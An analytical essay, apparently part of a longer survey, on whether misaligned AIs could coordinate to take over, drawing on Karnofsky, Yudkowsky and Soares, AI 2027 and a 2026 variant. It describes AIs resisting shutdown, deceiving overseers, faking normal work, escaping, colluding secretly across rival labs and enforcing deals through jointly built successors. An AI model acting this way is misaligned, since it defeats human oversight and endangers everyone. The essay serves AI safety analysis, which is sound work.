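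The Second World War is mixed evidence. The Soviet Union was not a democracy and had signed a pact with Germany in 1939, but from 1941 it did much of the Allies' fighting. Its alliance with the democracies was also one of convenience, but it lasted until they won, and an alliance of misaligned AIs would only need to last that long.

The comment is more convincing as an attack on one of Ruthenis's premises, that none of the AIs cares about people for their own sake. If some did, they too could use every method Yudkowsky describes, including verifying each other's intentions and building a successor that gave weight to human welfare. Humans wouldn't have to read any code, because these AIs could do it for them.

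The chance that at least one AI cares about people depends on how much the AIs differ. If each of 20 AIs has a 10% chance of caring, and the chances are independent, the probability that at least one cares is about 88%. If all 20 are built with the same methods and turn out the same way, the probability stays at 10%.

McCluskey discussed a similar hope, that people might build many AIs whose goals approximate human values, each with its own random mistakes. With enough AIs of equal bargaining power, the mistakes would cancel out and the AIs' consensus would match what humans want. The average goal of 20 AIs would be about 22% as far from human values as a typical single AI's goal if the mistakes were independent, but about 72% as far if half of the variance in the mistakes came from a shared cause. McCluskey thought it "wildly optimistic" to expect mostly unrelated mistakes.

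### The 2025 restatement

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that an AI that cared about people would change the outcome. In the catastrophe story in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, no other AI is as smart as the central character, Sable. In *Why did you tell a story with only one AI as smart as Sable?*, they say it doesn't really matter whether one AI or a collection of them carries out a plan to gain power at humanity's expense. They add that cooperating AIs would leave nothing for humans "unless one of them already cares about us". In the equal-shares example, such an AI could support humanity out of its own 5%, and the other 19 would lose nothing.

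Yudkowsky and Soares also changed the emphasis of the argument. In 2022, Yudkowsky left humans out of the deal because they couldn't reason about the AIs' code. In the answer on the rule of law in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, he and Soares first allow that a single AI might end up in control. Then, supposing several AIs share the world, they argue mainly from human weakness, saying that people would be too slow and limited to be worth including in a treaty. They discuss inspecting minds later, as a technical point supporting what the supplement calls an intuitive argument.

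This version is easier to defend against Christiano, because AIs don't have to read each other's code to ignore a party that can't resist them. But it explains less about the period when humans are still strong, which is when the AIs would have to begin. The supplement points out that humans never respected the property rights of dodos, but dodos didn't own anything that humans depended on and couldn't switch humans off. The supplement also notes that until fairly recently, people often didn't respect the property of humans from other cultures. This precedent is more worrying, because those victims could talk, trade and make promises, and many of them still lost their land.

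Even AIs that left humans out of every deal might have a reason not to take everything. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, uses a simple economic model to argue that a superintelligence bent on acquiring wealth would leave humans something "under surprisingly weak conditions". The model draws on three ideas. Rulers who compete for residents have to treat them better. A ruler who takes a steady share of everyone's income gains when they prosper. And people who trade on credit give a stronger partner a reason to leave them alone until they have produced what they owe.

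If the 20 superintelligences cooperated as closely as Yudkowsky expects, they would not need to compete for residents. They could still profit from what people produced, but they might profit more by using the same resources another way. Suppose people with some land and machines produce 100 a year and the AIs take 60. If robots could produce 70 with the same land and machines, after subtracting the cost of the robots, the AIs would earn 10 more by replacing the people.

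## 2022–2024: Karnofsky's population of AIs and the coordination it assumes

Yudkowsky expects superintelligences to make agreements with each other because they would be so much smarter than people. Holden Karnofsky, who directed AI strategy at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, argued that even AIs no more capable than people could kill, enslave or contain everyone if there were enough of them and they worked together. He made this argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog, Cold Takes.

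### A premise granted for the sake of argument

Karnofsky asks readers to suppose that, "for some weird reason", humans keep designing AIs that coordinate to try to overthrow humanity. He doesn't defend this premise in the essay. He asks only whether AIs could win, and leaves whether they would attack for later. He therefore concludes only that people could lose if AIs with roughly human skills turned on them together.

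Many people found the idea of AI going to war with humans comical, so Karnofsky started with whether AI could win. He thought that anyone who accepted that it could should worry before hearing any theory of why it would start a war. Few things could end civilization if they "tried", and he wanted people to ask why an AI that could do so would be safe.

That is a sensible way to decide which dangers deserve attention, but a reader can accept the conditional claim and still find its premise unlikely. The premise also combines two assumptions, that AIs want humans out of power and that they act together. AIs could all have goals that humans dislike and still obstruct one another.

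### Three hundred million copies

Karnofsky's estimate of how many AIs there might be relies on a report by his colleague Ajeya Cotra, who used comparisons with biology to estimate how much computing power a transformative AI would need. He imagines a single AI appearing around 2036 that can do more or less anything a person can do working remotely from a computer. Training it takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second.

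Dividing the first number by the second gives 10¹⁶ seconds of running time. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so the computation used to train the AI would be enough to run one copy for about 300 million years, or 300 million copies for a year. If training took a year, the same machines could run all 300 million copies at once, or four times as many if it took three months.

Karnofsky writes that this workforce would be more than 1,000 times the size of Intel's or Google's, more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces including reserves, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. He considers this only a starting point, because the AIs could earn money to rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each one, so their number might soon reach billions.

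The count depends heavily on the inputs. Karnofsky assumes that running each copy takes a tenth of the computing power in Cotra's central estimate. At the central estimate, the computing power used for training would run only 30 million copies. But he notes that using all of Cotra's central assumptions would give a higher number than his, at a later date.

One reader checked the estimate against the way companies train language models. The reader's rule of thumb was that spending as much on running a model as on training it produces about as much text as the model trained on, within a factor of ten. If a model trains on 20 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and a copy needs 20 million tokens to do a year of human work, a sum equal to the training budget would buy a million years of work, 300 times less than in Karnofsky's estimate. The reader was suspicious of his argument at first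 but later largely accepted it. Another reader doubted that people could manage hundreds of millions of new workers or find enough for them to do, but thought a takeover was plausible with fewer.

### Why numbers make coordination matter more

Karnofsky compares the AIs to a huge and fast-growing population of skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring down civilization over the internet. They would win much as a large country defeats a small one, by having more scientists, engineers and money. In the more familiar account, which Karnofsky takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, an AI wins by doing things no human can, such as inventing weapons nobody has thought of and making plans nobody can detect.

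This replaces one difficult assumption with another. Yudkowsky's argument about reading code applies only to minds well above the human level. Karnofsky's AIs have human-like abilities, so they might also have human-like trouble organizing a conspiracy. One reader pointed out that coordinating billions of agents is hard and thought the AIs would need some kind of government, which humans could disrupt. The reader also compared the AIs to slaves, whose revolts have usually failed. The revolt in Haiti succeeded, but slaveholders often stayed in power while heavily outnumbered.

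Karnofsky covers the mechanics of coordination in a footnote, where he says he won't go into detail but that AIs seem to have many options, "such as by opening their own email accounts and emailing each other". An AI using email would still have to decide whether to believe the messages it received, and people could read them too.

Coordination matters most when people try to switch the AIs off. In an appendix, Karnofsky describes how AIs might first acquire a safe "headquarters". In one version, they behave well while companies give them more and more work, then recruit human allies by deception, threats or sincere promises of better treatment after the takeover. These allies buy property and rent computers for the AIs. In another, the AIs take over a company's servers and fake the signs of ordinary work. From a headquarters, they could earn money, develop weapons and build robots that they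 secretly control.

People would presumably use other AIs to look for all this. Karnofsky says twice that the AIs would have especially good prospects if the ones humans relied on for help joined them. He doesn't say how well the plan would work if those AIs reported it.

Karnofsky considers the hope that AIs belonging to different companies and governments would keep each other in check. He calls this a reasonable objection to many horror stories about new technology, but thinks it fails if AIs are willing to coordinate against humans. In that case, he says, what matters is the total number and resources of AIs compared with humans.

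But the total is only useful if we know which side each AI would take. Suppose four companies each run 300 million copies of their own model. If all four models rebel, humans face 1.2 billion AIs. If only one rebels and the others stay loyal, its 300 million copies face 900 million other AIs and all of humanity, and would probably lose.

Like Christiano, Karnofsky expects AIs to wait for a good opportunity. A reader replied that waiting is risky, because people who know how to build one such AI will build others, and any of those might strike first and defeat the one that waited. This risk gives an AI a reason to move early, when humans have a better chance of stopping it, unless it expects later AIs to be partners rather than rivals.

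Karnofsky also describes a takeover by copies of a single AI, which needs no cooperation between different AIs. Even if people were cautious and ran very few AIs, there would still be many computers that could run more. One AI could break into enough of them to copy itself, recruit a few humans, and rent more machines with the money it made.

### Why similar training might give similar aims

Karnofsky turned to motives in *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, also published in 2022. He uses "aim" in roughly the sense that a chess program aims for checkmate. It calculates which moves lead there and picks them, without wanting anything as a person would. He assumes that companies train powerful AIs by trial and error, push them toward ever more ambitious tasks and take no special precautions.

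Karnofsky thinks that under those assumptions AIs would probably acquire aims that nobody intended, partly because the people who judge their answers make mistakes. In his example, he is training an AI and has a mistaken belief about relations between men and women before agriculture, so he marks the AI wrong when it answers correctly and right when it tells him what he already believes.

An AI trained on a judge's marks could learn to answer honestly or to say whatever the judge will accept. If the judge is right about 95 questions out of 100, an honest AI gets 95 good marks and one that caters to the judge gets 100, so training favors the AI that caters to the judge. A panel of judges might catch some of these answers, but an AI that could deceive the panel too would score higher than one that couldn't.

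The process could also give AIs from different companies something in common. Human judges share many blind spots, so companies that use similar methods might all reward the same kind of deception. Karnofsky suggests that common training methods might consistently produce AIs that seek "digital representations of human approval", such as the high scores they received in training.

Karnofsky raises this possibility in answering whether AIs with different goals would balance each other out. He thinks they might, but he would be very nervous about counting on it. Similar training could leave them with the same dangerous aims. Even if their aims differed, they might defeat humanity together and then divide the world by fighting or making a deal. He says that agreements between AIs could be easier to verify and enforce, and that AIs might be willing to wipe out humans and radically reshape the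 world, which humans would be unlikely to agree to.

Karnofsky offers these as suggestions, in only a few sentences. When a reader asked why AIs should be expected to coordinate at all, he said he didn't think there was a clear answer. He still thought it reasonably likely that AIs would share many goals, and that they would find it easier to coordinate with each other than with humans, if highly similar processes had produced them all.

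Even if Karnofsky is right that similar training gives AIs similar aims, they might not be on the same side. Two people who both want to be king are enemies because their aims are so similar. An AI that wants high scores for itself may not care what scores another AI gets. Conflict over scores might be mild, since false records could satisfy all the AIs, as in Christiano's 2021 story. Conflict over power and resources, which Karnofsky also lists among the things AIs might seek, would be sharper, because whatever one AI controls is unavailable to the others.

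### Copies, related models and rivals

The premise that AIs would coordinate is most plausible for copies of a single model. They have the same weights, so if one has the goal of a world with more paperclips, they all do. Each can also predict much of the others' behavior by considering what it would do itself. One of Karnofsky's readers thought that a million copies would be equivalent to a single AI.

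Copies of an AI might be less united than this scenario assumes. A critic of takeover scenarios knew of no strong argument that copies would automatically act together, and suggested that each might want things for itself. Copies also work for different customers and see different information, so one may find an opportunity the others don't know about.

Karnofsky's 300 million AIs are all copies of one model, so a rebellion by all of them would not require an alliance between AIs with different goals. The estimate shows how large one party to an alliance could be, but it is not evidence that different parties would join forces.

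Different models from one company have less in common than copies of a single model, but they still share a lot. They may begin as the same trained network, which the company then adjusts for different jobs, and the same people may judge their answers. They might also share computers and communication channels, although the company can monitor those more closely than anyone else can. Their interests may conflict when the company replaces an old model with a new one, because the old model has little reason to help its replacement unless they have the same goals. It might do better by warning people about the new model.

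Rival companies' models may have learned from much of the same public text and from judges who make similar mistakes. But they have different private data and instructions, and they normally can't examine each other's weights. Each company would also be glad to catch a competitor's model misbehaving. The models might still make a deal, but they would face all the problems of trust that Dai and Yudkowsky tried to solve.

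People who hope for a balance of power mostly have in mind models built by rivals. Karnofsky's argument from similar training is weakest for these models, because it predicts that they will resemble each other but doesn't explain how they would come to trust each other.

### Who else can read the e-mail?

One reader of the first essay thought AI workers were unlikely to unite, because the companies running them would want to keep them under control. The reader expected the companies to use other AIs for oversight, along with every available tool for examining what happens inside a model. The reader thought it obvious that each company would inspect its own AIs, but saw no reason why AIs with different owners should be transparent to each other.

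Karnofsky answered that the reader was assuming powerful methods for making AIs do what companies intend. He said that people disagreed about whether such methods would exist, and that in any case the essay was only about what would happen if AIs did aim to defeat humanity.

The reader replied that the objection depended on whether AIs would want to coordinate and be willing and able to, rather than on those methods. The reader asked how even AIs that wanted to coordinate could trust each other, since every proposed method of building trust between them also seemed useful for overseeing them. If AIs plotted by e-mail, for example, a person might be able to pretend to be an AI and ask about the plans, or the overseers might be able to see the mailboxes.

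This is a good objection because it applies to the premise itself. The scenario requires that AIs can verify each other's intentions while humans can't verify anything, and the objection makes that combination less likely. The conclusion depends heavily on treating the two abilities as independent. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that there is a 50% chance that AIs have a reliable way to check each other's intentions and a 50% chance that humans have one. If the two are independent, there is a 25% chance that only the AIs have one. If humans have a method in 80% of the cases where AIs do, that chance falls to 10%.

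The possibility of impersonation should also make AIs more cautious, since an invitation to rebel may come from one of their own company's testers. To rule that out, the invitation would have to contain something a tester couldn't fake.

Someone else objected that an AI much smarter than the inspection tools could probably outmaneuver them. Another participant asked why people wouldn't use increasingly capable AIs to build better tools. They might, but only if the AIs building the tools were honest. In the second essay, Karnofsky suggests a separate problem, which is that even if the tools work, people may learn to read an AI's thoughts without learning how to change them. They would then know that their AIs had goals of their own, and would have to choose between using the AIs anyway and waiting while someone less cautious went ahead.

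### One coalition or many?

Critics also questioned whether AIs would see themselves as one side against humans. Matthew Barnett wrote in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes* in April 2024 that even AIs with their own goals would probably seek legal rights, take jobs and trade for property. People would gain too, because trade benefits both parties. Barnett compared such AIs to genetically engineered humans, who might become much smarter than everyone else but would not therefore try to overthrow the government.

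The comparison shows that intelligence alone doesn't make anyone a revolutionary. It is a weaker guide to AIs' motives, because engineered humans would still have families and probably most ordinary human feelings. Barnett thought AIs would largely share human social and moral concepts because they learn from human data, and was impressed by how ethically GPT-4 reasoned about strange hypotheticals. An AI can understand a moral concept without acting on it. Barnett acknowledged this possibility but found it less plausible.

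A commenter argued more fully against a single AI coalition in online comments from 2024. Wealth, national power and business revenue are unequally distributed, but one party rarely has more than 80% of any of them. A single AI would therefore be unlikely to overpower the world, and AIs would have to combine to do it. The commenter saw no natural, unified coalition of AIs against all humans, and instead expected humans, companies and AIs to compete, with no clear line between the aligned and the misaligned.

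The commenter also doubted that a takeover would be worth the trouble, because war is wasteful and risky, and people too weak to resist AIs would pose no threat to them. Jeff Bezos, for example, has no need to rob a minimum-wage worker to protect his position. On this view, AIs could become far richer than humans by selling their work, and could leave humans alone.

A researcher who defended the takeover argument replied that AIs had an obvious incentive to collude. They could share the world's resources with humans, who would keep the majority, or they could disempower humans and divide everything among themselves. The researcher saw no strong reason to expect misaligned AIs to trade much with humans if the AIs could take over together.

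The strength of this reply depends on how much the AIs already own. Suppose a war would destroy 5% of everything, the winners would take the rest, and AIs that lost would get nothing. If AIs already owned 90% of the world, they would gain from a war only if they had more than about a 95% chance of winning. If they owned 10%, a chance of about 11% would be enough. So the researcher's argument is more persuasive if AIs are strong while humans still own most things, and the commenter's is more persuasive if AIs have already grown rich peacefully.

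The destruction might matter less to an AI with very long plans. Another participant argued that if AIs could go on to build vast structures in space, even a war that set them back 50 years might seem negligible. The risk of losing would still matter, and it would be higher if some AIs fought on the human side.

The reply also assumes that the AIs could coordinate, which the commenter was disputing. It describes what a population of AIs would do if they could take over together, just as Karnofsky describes what would happen if they coordinated. It explains why they would collude, but not how they would form one group and trust each other enough to act.

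A different participant suggested why AIs might feel pressed to join forces. People using powerful AI might quickly get better at controlling AIs, so any misaligned AIs with an advantage would expect to lose it soon. Humans couldn't easily hand over a large share of power within a few years, even if they wanted to. If AIs could own property but not vote, and acquired 95% of the world's capital in that time, governments might well tax or seize it. AIs with otherwise unrelated goals would then share an interest in preventing that.

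The commenter accepted that this was a real problem and found it significantly more convincing than other arguments for a sudden, violent takeover. The proposed remedy was to give AIs legal rights and bring them into existing institutions, so that they would have fewer shared grievances. That could remove one reason for AIs to unite, but it would also give more power to AIs whose goals people had failed to control. Some AIs would also want humans out of the way even if the law treated them well.

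## 2025–2026: Deals between rival nations' AIs in AI 2027 and a 2026 variant

Karnofsky left open how AIs from different companies would reach an agreement. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes such an agreement between two particular AIs and a way to enforce it. In the scenario, the AIs of two invented companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China, take over AI research and then surpass people at nearly everything. The scenario draws on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants act out a crisis, and on comments from more than 100 people.

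The story splits in two in October 2027. Some researchers suspect that OpenBrain's best AI, Agent-4, is working against them, and a committee of company managers and government officials must decide whether to keep using it. They vote six to four to carry on in the "race" ending, and six to four to slow down and reassess in the "slowdown" ending. The authors wrote the race ending first, based on what seemed most plausible to them, then looked for the most likely way that people could stay in control from the same starting point. An American AI and a Chinese AI strike a secret deal in both endings, but only one is against humanity as a whole.

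### The race ending

In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 wants a mix of things that its training rewarded, such as doing research, gaining knowledge and influence, and not being shut down. It cares about people's preferences roughly as much as most people care about those of insects. It designs a successor, Agent-5, whose only goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. By mid-2028 Agent-5 advises the American government and manages much of the economy, and most people trust it.

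The Chinese AI, DeepCent-2, is less capable than Agent-5, but it recognizes that Agent-5 is doing what it would do itself if it had the chance. Kokotajlo and colleagues note that the two "aren't trivially allies", because their goals are somewhat different. The AIs nevertheless agree to support each other's interests against the humans. The story describes the agreement in one sentence and doesn't give its terms.

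The two sides' AIs then appear to work against each other. Agent-5 tells American generals that China is using DeepCent's models to build terrifying weapons, and the Chinese AIs make the same argument in Beijing. Both governments respond by giving their AIs more factories and more control over weapons. This suits both AIs, since each one's buildup gives the other a better case for its own. But it also gives each the means to attack the other, and the scenario doesn't explain what keeps the 2028 agreement in force until the AIs can make it binding.

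That happens in 2029, when the two countries agree to stop arming. The AIs propose that both sides replace them with a jointly built successor called Consensus-1, which is supposed to help America, China and everyone else flourish. It actually pursues a compromise between the goals of the two AIs it replaces, which "didn't want to have to fight each other". As in *Colossus*, rival superpowers end up under the control of one machine, but this time they install it themselves and celebrate. Consensus-1 waits until it is very sure of winning, then kills almost everyone in 2030.

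Humans also have a chance to make a deal. In November 2027 the Chinese leader, frightened by evidence that the AIs might be misaligned, offers large concessions in exchange for a treaty to pause AI development. OpenBrain's leaders ask the president why America should stop when it is winning, and the race continues.

According to the footnotes in *AI 2027*, Consensus-1 ultimately serves Agent-4 and its Chinese counterpart, since Agent-5 exists to serve Agent-4. *AI 2027* compares these AIs to the "conditioners" in C. S. Lewis's *The Abolition of Man*, people with the power to make all later generations whatever they please. According to another footnote, the Chinese AI also has a place in the resulting world and may have different drives, but the details were left out because they didn't seem important.

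Those details matter for the solidarity claim because two AIs with different goals would be most likely to quarrel over how to divide what they had won. The story ends with an Earth covered in laboratories and data centers, which is Agent-4's idea of utopia. If DeepCent's AI wants much the same and doesn't mind who runs it, agreement is easy. The two AIs may also have more in common than their nationalities suggest, because China stole the weights of Agent-2, a predecessor of Agent-4, early in 2027, and DeepCent trained that model further before it had to start building its own.

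### Replacing both AIs a piece at a time

Dai suggested in 2008 that two AIs could build a third and hand everything over to it. *AI 2027* adds a way for armed rivals to make this handover gradually. The two AIs first design a successor that will pursue a compromise between them or always obey an agreed treaty. Each side then replaces its own AI with the successor, a few machines at a time, while the other side watches.

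Suppose each side has 100 units of computers, robots and weapons, and one side breaks the agreement when both have converted 30. It still controls its 70 unconverted units, but its 30 converted units will now fight for the treaty, as will all 100 units on the other side. It therefore has 70 units against 130. The scenario describes the 30% case in words, and the same arithmetic applies at any stage of the conversion.

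| Share converted on each side | Units the defector controls | Units against it |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 100 | 100 |
| **30%** | 70 | 130 |
| **50%** | 50 | 150 |
| **90%** | 10 | 190 |

Once each side has converted a fraction *f* of its machines, a defector has 100(1 − *f*) units and faces 100(1 + *f*). Cheating becomes less attractive with every step, so the AIs need no goodwill. Hiding a few data centers wouldn't help much either. A side that secretly kept back a tenth of its machines would have 10 units against 190, as in the last row, and its own converted machines would be searching for the hidden ones.

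Converting first is also safer than it seems. If one side converted everything and the other then attacked without having converted anything, the attacker would have 100 units against 100, just as before the deal. But only the side that hadn't converted would still have the option of attacking, so each side has reason to insist that the other keep pace.

The deal is harder to start when the sides are unequal. In August 2027 OpenBrain has about twice as much computing power as DeepCent. If that ratio held for everything that mattered in a war, Agent-5 would start with 200 units against DeepCent-2's 100. After both had converted 10%, Agent-5 could defect with 180 units against 120. It would lose its advantage only after converting a quarter of its units, when the sides would be even at 150 each. DeepCent-2 could ask Agent-5 to convert that quarter before converting any of its own units, but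 Agent-5 would have to want the deal enough to agree.

The arithmetic leaves out some practical problems. A defector might cut the power to converted machines on its own territory before they could fight. More seriously, the successor has to be loyal to the treaty. If one AI had secretly made the successor loyal to itself, the gradual replacement meant to prevent betrayal would help that AI betray its rival. Once 30% of each side had been converted, it would control all 100 of its own units and 30 of its rival's, against the rival's remaining 70.

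### Whether an AI could build the successor

The plan assumes that AIs can reliably give a successor the goals they choose. Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge that this is impossible today, but think it will be easy once someone has worked out how to align a superintelligence. They argue that an AI that could build a successor to follow a company's rules could build one to follow a treaty just as well.

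In the race ending, Agent-4 has already done something similar in making Agent-5. Its 300,000 copies work at 60 times human speed, doing 1.5 million years of research in a month. Like a human, Agent-4 can't easily tell which of its many drives are its real goals, so it takes a shortcut: it tells Agent-5 to keep Agent-4 safe and powerful, and leaves the rest for later. Consensus-1 can't take the same shortcut so easily, because it has to serve two AIs. Their wishes will conflict sooner or later, and a deal between them has to specify what happens then.

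Gatlen, a reader who accepted much of the forecast, found this cooperation implausible but agreed that the two AIs might have good reason to make a deal. Even a weaker DeepCent could get China to threaten American labs or bomb their data centers, or could convince the world to shut both AIs down. Gatlen put the chance that this would make a deal worthwhile at about 70%, assuming that negotiating had no downsides. This helps explain why Agent-5 would share anything with an AI so far behind it, a question the race ending leaves open.

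Gatlen questions whether the AIs could carry out the deal. If Agent-5 is much more capable, DeepCent-2 can't tell whether Agent-5 is designing an honest successor. Gatlen compares this to what economists call a lemon problem. When only the seller knows a used car's faults, buyers will pay less for every car, and owners of good ones may then refuse to sell. Similarly, DeepCent-2 might demand so much to cover the risk of being cheated that an honest Agent-5 would refuse the deal. The work could also take long enough for the humans to grow suspicious or for someone to build a better AI.

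Gatlen's most basic objection, which resembles Paulson's doubt about merging, is that an AI's values are not a separate part that an engineer could remove and install elsewhere. Gatlen saw a 90% chance that Agent-5 would need more than a year to extract and transplant its own values with over 99% accuracy, but admitted that it wasn't clear what such a figure would mean. The difficulty might grow exponentially with model size. Gatlen also gave Agent-4 only a 7% chance of aligning Agent-5 well enough in the month that the story allows. An AI that feared being replaced by a successor it had built alone would presumably worry even more about one that a rival had helped to design.

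All of these probabilities are Gatlen's intuitions, and they apply more strongly to one kind of successor than the other. An AI that blends its parents' values has to contain them, but an AI that only enforces a treaty doesn't. If the treaty gives each parent half the available resources, the enforcer needs to know where the boundary is and who has crossed it, and each parent can go on pursuing goals that nobody has written down. The Consensus-1 of the race ending inherits the values of both parents, so it is the harder kind to build. An enforcer is easier, though it would still have to be reliable, and a treaty that lasted for centuries would raise cases its designers never thought of.

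Gatlen suggested that the AIs might avoid building a successor by agreeing to a kind of Russian roulette. Suppose a fight had a 50% chance of destroying both AIs, a 40% chance of leaving Agent-5 in control and a 10% chance of leaving DeepCent in control. They could instead hold a lottery with an 80% chance of deleting DeepCent and a 20% chance of deleting Agent-5. Each would double its chance of winning, and neither would have to merge its values with the other's.

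As Gatlen recognized, this contract has its own commitment problem, since no stronger third party can make the loser comply. If Agent-5 lost the draw, it would get nothing by letting itself be deleted, but it would have a 40% chance of winning a fight. DeepCent would have a 10% chance. So the loser would always do better to fight, and each AI would know this before the draw. Gradual replacement is harder to write into a contract, but it reduces the temptation to break the agreement, because a party that does so late has less to fight with.

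### The slowdown ending

In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain first cuts the shared memory that connects half a million copies of Agent-4. Researchers then question isolated copies about their earlier work. The copies cannot communicate, but they still give the same excuse, that the work is too complicated for humans to understand. They contradict each other when the researchers ask about details. This is fiction, but it is a reasonable guess at how well identical AIs could coordinate without communicating. They might all pick the obvious strategy and still fail at anything that required them to invent the same facts.

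OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and builds a series of more transparent AIs. One of them, Safer-4, is superintelligent and does what its American masters want. China also suspects that its AI is misaligned, but fears falling behind and chooses a quick fix that doesn't work. At a summit in June 2028, American diplomats say they can prove that DeepCent-2 is misaligned if China lets them examine the model's weights. The Chinese suspect a trick and refuse.

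In July DeepCent-2 secretly makes Safer-4 an offer. It admits that it cares nothing for China and wants to spend the future collecting power, computers and certain kinds of information. Safer-4 replies that its own alignment succeeded, and that it will one day help Americans and their allies settle the universe. The two then divide space roughly according to power, so Safer-4 gets most of the resources because its side is stronger. DeepCent-2 has little interest in Earth, and for a few percent more of the resources it will let Safer-4 overthrow the Chinese government.

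The AIs don't trust each other at all, so they build a Consensus-1 here too, this time to enforce the division. They also design chips that can run only Consensus-1. The two countries install these chips under a public peace treaty, and its inspections also enforce the AIs' secret treaty. Inspectors don't need to find every old chip, because once Consensus-1 runs on a large majority of chips in both countries, a government that wanted to attack the other would first have to win a civil war against its own machines.

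Safer-4 tells the White House everything, while DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the peace treaty. Around 2030, the AIs help a pro-democracy movement remove the Chinese leadership in a bloodless coup. A world government then forms under United Nations branding, with the United States plainly in charge.

DeepCent-2 shows no solidarity with other AIs in this ending. It bargains with an AI that serves humans as readily as it bargained with Agent-5, and it betrays China because the other side has more to offer. This fits the bargain version of the claim, and also the objection to Ruthenis that AIs partly aligned with humans might form their own coalition. Safer-4 can check for the Americans that Consensus-1 will act as promised, which they can't do themselves.

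The Chinese government is in the same position as all humans in the race ending, because its own AI negotiates on its behalf and then betrays it. The Americans could not easily warn it. In a footnote, AI 2027 considers whether the White House could prove its honesty with an excellent AI-built lie detector. China wouldn't trust one built by American AIs, and the Chinese AIs could sabotage one they built themselves to make the Americans appear to be lying.

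### The 2026 variant

Gatlen also asked why *AI 2027* treats DeepCent as a close competitor of OpenBrain but leaves out companies like Google DeepMind and Anthropic. A later scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, includes OpenBrain's American rivals. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published it on its blog on January 11, 2026. Its author was Steven Veld, a fellow of MATS, a program that trains AI safety researchers. Kokotajlo and his coauthor Eli Lifland helped Veld with the scenario and broadly agreed that its events were at least plausible.

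Veld's two main changes were to give OpenBrain two American competitors only a month behind it and to have Agent-4 resist being shut down. One competitor, Elaris Labs, builds Elara-3, an AI that is aligned with its makers. Veld argued that having more companies makes it more likely both that at least one will succeed at alignment and that at least one will fail, so the overall effect on safety is uncertain. Elaris succeeds partly because Veld was more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the group.

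Agent-4 expects OpenBrain to shut it down, so it lets China steal a copy of itself. The Chinese AI, Deep-1, is supposed to study the copy for DeepCent, but Deep-1 is also misaligned, and it is wary of both Agent-4 and its own makers. It decides to cooperate with Agent-4.

The two AIs then combine their operations, which Veld compares to a corporate merger. Hundreds of thousands of copies of both work side by side throughout DeepCent's research. Agent-4 contributes its knowledge of how to build better AIs, and Deep-1 provides computers and a position inside a powerful country. Each keeps its own goals and still wants to end up dominant, unlike Dai's merging AIs, which would blend their goals.

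In the commentary on the scenario, Veld says that each AI's best policy is to cooperate while that benefits it and betray the other once it can seize power alone. Mutual dependence prevents this betrayal because neither AI can at any point take over without the other. This arrangement is much less demanding than building a successor because the AIs don't have to read each other's code or control what a new AI wants. Even AIs that had not solved alignment could therefore use it.

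The arrangement is also more fragile, because Agent-4 contributes knowledge, which it can't take back. Deep-1 soon becomes nearly as capable as Agent-4, and DeepCent renames it Deep-2 and freezes the copies of Agent-4. Deep-2 could then have abandoned Agent-4, which had little left to teach it. An AI in Agent-4's position might prefer to hand over its knowledge in installments. The scenario passes quickly over this, the arrangement's weakest point, and keeps the alliance going. Agent-4 later becomes useful again by escaping and gaining influence over other countries' governments and weapons. More than a dozen countries, including Russia, India and Brazil, choose to run it because they fear American domination.

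By late November 2027, the two AIs control considerable military power but estimate their chance of taking over the world at only 10%. Most of that chance depends on getting humans to fight each other. Waiting would worsen their position, because the United States has far more computing power and is using it to improve Elara-3.

Suppose the two AIs would divide a conquered world two to one in Deep-2's favor, as they later divide their share of space. On the figures above, a joint attempt would then be worth 6.7% of everything to Deep-2 and 3.3% to Agent-4. Deep-2 would do better to act alone if it thought it had more than a 6.7% chance of succeeding without help. A fairly small improvement in Deep-2's position could therefore end the partnership, and Agent-4 would have to watch for it.

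### Half, a quarter and a quarter

In December Iran attacks one of Elaris's data centers, and Russia and China threaten a nuclear response if the United States keeps advancing its AI. The United States retaliates but avoids a wider war, so Agent-4 and Deep-2 lose their best chance of a takeover. They approach Elara-3 and offer to leave Earth alone in return for most of the rest of the universe. The three agree that Deep-2 will get 50% of space and the other two 25% each, with Elara-3 managing its share for the United States and its allies.

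Veld attributes the two-to-one split between the misaligned AIs to Deep-2's stronger backing. Deep-2 has more computing power and the trust of the Chinese leadership, and China is much more powerful than any of the countries that run Agent-4.

The weaker side's three-quarters share of space is harder to explain. Veld acknowledges that this is more than a fair share, since Agent-4 and Deep-2 would probably lose a war. But Elara-3 hates the death and destruction a war would cause and, like the humans it represents, would rather be sure of a smaller share than risk losing everything. Agent-4 and Deep-2 are more willing to gamble because they expect the United States to make them irrelevant if they do nothing, and they consider whole galaxies worth a large risk of destruction.

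A rough calculation shows how much the deal depends on these attitudes. If the two AIs care only about their expected share of space, fighting is worth 10% to them and the deal is worth 75%, so they would have accepted far less. If the human side wins whenever they lose, fighting is worth 90% to Elara-3 and the deal only 25%. Ignoring the harm of the war itself, Elara-3 should accept only if it thinks a quarter of space is at least nine-tenths as good as all of it.

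That makes some sense, because someone who mainly wants humanity to survive and live well might see little difference between a quarter of the universe and all of it, and would give up a great deal to avoid a war fought with biological weapons. But the calculation suggests that caring about people is a disadvantage in this kind of negotiation, because an AI that cares about casualties will make concessions to prevent them. An aligned AI might need to be able to refuse to give in to some threats, or misaligned AIs would have an incentive to keep making them.

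One reader thought the shares needed more explanation. The reader argued that if Deep-2 and humanity could each destroy the other, each should get half. To win anything more for Agent-4, the two misaligned AIs would have to commit to destroying the world unless they received a larger share.

Another reader, commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog, pointed out that Agent-4 and Deep-2 would have to prove they had the power they claimed, although they had been working to hide their weapons. Revealing the weapons to Elara-3 would help it find and destroy them, but without proof Elara-3 might reasonably think the two AIs were bluffing. The reader also wondered why other countries would sign a treaty in which the United States gave up its lead for no reason they could see.

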